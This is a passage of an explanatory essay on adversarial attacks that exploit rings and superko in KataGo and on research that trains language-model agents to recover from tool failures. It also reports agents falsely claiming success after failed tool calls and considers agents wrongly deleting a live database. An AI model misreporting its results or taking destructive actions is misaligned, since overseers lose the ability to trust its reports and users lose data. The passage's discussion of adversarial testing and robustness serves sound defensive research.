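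Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a mixture of the two designs, which they call ResTNet. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. The original ring adversary then played 720 games against each network, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring.

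| | Convolutional | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the ring adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting who ends up with each point in ring positions | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Correct predictions for ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Games won against four older KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The mixed network improved on *ladders* as well as rings. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a stone far away, so the network probably combines distant information better. It was also stronger in ordinary play, whereas the nine rounds of adversarial training had made KataGo weaker.

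These results are compatible with those of Tseng and colleagues. Ju and colleagues used an adversary that had trained against KataGo and did not train a new one against their own network. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe against that adversary until Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further. The mixed network may be harder to attack, but it has been tested only against an adversary trained on a different network.

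KataGo's first official release with support for transformers came out in July 2026, and the first transformers joined its public training run on 25 August. A transformer is now the run's strongest network. According to KataGo's website, recent investigations suggest that training problems are still holding these networks back. The site's updates report no tests on rings or superko.

There is little reason to assume the new design has fixed either weakness. The transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues still misjudged rings. The superko mistake involves a small shape in one corner, so better access to distant stones may not help. Anyone with the new networks could repeat Wu's superko test on them. A proper test on rings would take longer because it would require training a new adversary.

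### Too few examples, or the wrong opponent?

Wu thinks that adding positions hasn't solved the problem because there are so many kinds of ring fight. A ring can be large or small, and it may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be safe, doomed or undecided. The ring may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. The outcome also depends on how many liberties each group has. Self-play covers the equivalent ordinary fights fairly well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings.

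A rough count shows the scale of the problem. Suppose there are five sizes of ring, three kinds of eye, three conditions for the inner group and three kinds of race, and that each of three groups can have one to six liberties. That makes

$$5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 6^3 = 29{,}160$$

kinds of fight. If 0.3% of practice games started from ring positions, KataGo's recent weekly rate would produce about 64,000 such games a year, or roughly two for each kind. These categories are invented and ignore many details, so the real number of kinds is probably much higher.

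Tseng and colleagues put more of the blame on self-play. They suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim more directly at a Nash equilibrium. DeepNash, which takes the second approach, has worked in the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues did not try either approach in Go.

The results so far fit Wu's explanation well. Training on positions from one adversary nearly eliminated that adversary's wins, but a slightly different ring could still defeat the same network. Self-play can't be the whole cause, because the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games lost 70% of its games from ring positions. Rings are rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than who plays the games. But that network was much weaker than the best KataGo networks, so some of its losses may have had other causes.

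The nine rounds of training are a limited test of the other explanation. The program faced a different opponent in 18% of its games and remained vulnerable. But each adversary developed from the previous one and all of them used rings, so they were far less varied than the population Tseng and colleagues have in mind.

The two explanations overlap, because more varied opponents could provide the missing examples. Neither fully explains why people learn to handle rings so easily. Someone who knows to count a ring's liberties only once can apply this to all 29,160 kinds of ring without having seen each one. KataGo's network seems not to have learned such a general method, so it may need an enormous number of examples to do the same.

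Collecting those examples by hand looks unpromising. Training adversaries to find them is more systematic, but it took 18 times as much computing as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for attacks that need less computing. They also suggest updating a program while its attackers are still training, so that the attackers no longer have a fixed target. Wu's update in February 2024 was a slow version of this.

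### Training language-model agents on tool failures

Language-model agents can train on tool failures much as KataGo trains on rings. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) built more than 50,000 training examples from recorded runs of agents using tools. It inserted failures such as timeouts, cut off each run at the failure, and had GPT-5 write a recovery.

The researchers then trained models to imitate these examples, with extra weight on the recovery:

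$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{recovery}}$$

The second term measures the same kind of error as the first, but only on the text that follows a recovery marker. When a trained agent runs into an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the advice given for it. The advice is to wait longer before each retry if a server is overloaded, and to stop and report the problem if a permission is missing.

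The share of failures from which the agents recovered rose substantially:

| Model | Original model | Trained, without the look-up | Trained, with the look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

The Llama agent also falsely claimed success less often, after 19% of its failures instead of 82%. The trained agents often took more steps, with Gemma's average rising from about 2.1 per task to 3.2.

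These numbers probably overstate how well the agents would do with real tools, because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results. Vuddanti and colleagues report that the agents did almost as well with unfamiliar tools. But their figures for unseen errors are identical to those in their main results, so those figures add little evidence. Many of the stored failures also include a clear error message, so the look-up would be less useful when a tool fails silently.

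Later studies report smaller gains. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen et al., 2026) controlled what an agent had to do to recover from a fault. In some practice tasks the agent could recover by retrying, in others it had to switch to another tool, and in the rest no tool could complete the task. Without this control, an agent that always retries can look skilful just because the fault goes away.

Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks for a shop and tested it on 402 other tasks. During the test, some versions of the model also received written notes that listed alternative tools, gave rules for retrying, and estimated how often agents recovered from each error.

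| | Tasks completed with working tools | With faulty tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained model | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Original model with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained model with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than the training, but after each task the software updated the estimates according to whether the agent had really succeeded, which a deployed agent might not know. If it believed a false confirmation, it would record a failure as a success.

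The notes worked best when the tool reported an error. For timeouts, they raised the original model's success rate from 12.4% to 32.5%. When a tool returned a false fact with no warning, notes alone lowered the rate from 33.8% to 29.2%, while training and notes together raised it to 39.8%. Training may therefore matter more for silent failures. But each trained model came from a single training run, so the differences between fault types are uncertain.

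Chen and colleagues gave no reward for stopping when a task was impossible, because they didn't want agents to give up too early, so their results can't show whether the model learned when to stop. Lv and colleagues had more direct success, using examples of refusal to teach a small model to report broken tools almost every time.

*Agent-Reflex* tried to train agents to recover from mistakes without notes. Its software returns an agent to the point just before its first mistake and gives it a hint about how to recover. If the agent then completes the task, the run becomes a training example, with the hint removed. The hints came from comparing successful and failed runs by nine models.

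This training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score on *AgentNoiseBench* from 12.3 to 29.1, compared with 55.8 for GPT-5.2. Much of the gain came from greater general ability. On the customer-service tasks, the model's score rose from 26.2% to 62.1% with working tools and from 14.1% to 38.4% with unreliable ones. The proportion of the score lost to faults fell only modestly, from 46% to 38%.

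As an agent improves, it makes different mistakes, so a fixed collection of old ones becomes less useful. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) presents a method that trains the agent on its current mistakes instead. Whenever an attempt fails, a second model explains the error and the agent tries several ways to recover. The method raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

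A moderate number of failed tool calls doesn't seem to disrupt training much. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* reports that test results stayed fairly stable when up to 5% of calls failed during training, but clear drawbacks appeared at 10%.

*PALADIN*, *Bench2Robust* and *Agent-Reflex* all test repaired agents on faults chosen without regard to the agents' remaining weaknesses. This resembles testing KataGo against an old adversary. An agent that recovers from 90% of such faults might still fail almost every time against someone who searches for the other 10%.

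### Changing the tool or the rule

Developers can also change the environment so that mistakes are less likely or do less harm. In the shop tasks, Chen and colleagues added five tools that gave other ways to get the same data, such as finding a product by name. When tools were faulty, the original model's success rate rose from 20.1% to 31.9% with these additions, a bigger gain than reinforcement learning alone had achieved.

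The size of this benefit is uncertain because the researchers also changed which tools they blocked when they added the new ones. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the success rate rose only from 23.2% to 26.4%.

Clearer information from tools should also help. In the study by Tian and colleagues, a short explanation of the fault raised scores far more than extra attempts. The researchers supplied those explanations, but a tool could often do the same. A customer search that displayed "showing 100 of 260 records" would prevent the mistake in the heater example. In the airline tests by He and colleagues, a cue to reread the reservation made agents less likely to rely on a false confirmation. Neither change would help if the tool could not detect the problem.

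Making an action reversible limits the damage without making the agent any more reliable. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database with probability $p$, the loss would cost $L$, and someone notices in time to undo the deletion with probability $r$. The expected loss is

$$p\,(1-r)\,L$$

Training can lower $p$, and a delay such as Railway's 48 hours can raise $r$. If training halves $p$ and the delay raises $r$ from 0 to 0.9, the expected loss falls by 95%. The delay also protects against human mistakes, but it can't undo a payment that has gone out or an email that someone has read.

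Actions like these could also require a person's approval, but this works only if the request makes the consequences clear. A person could easily approve "Delete volume?" by mistake. Naming the live database and its backups in the request would give them a real chance to refuse. Approval also takes time and attention, so it suits rare and irreversible actions better than routine ones.

Sometimes developers can remove the unusual rule. Switching to situational superko, for example, would make the gift attack pointless. They can't do this for the ring attack, because it depends on capture, and Go would not be the same game without capture.

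Changing a rule can also have side effects. The ban on early passing stopped one attack on KataGo but forced the program to make losing moves in other positions. Changing a software tool carries a similar risk, because other programs may depend on the old behaviour. A script that deletes a test database and immediately creates another with the same name could fail if deletion began to take 48 hours.
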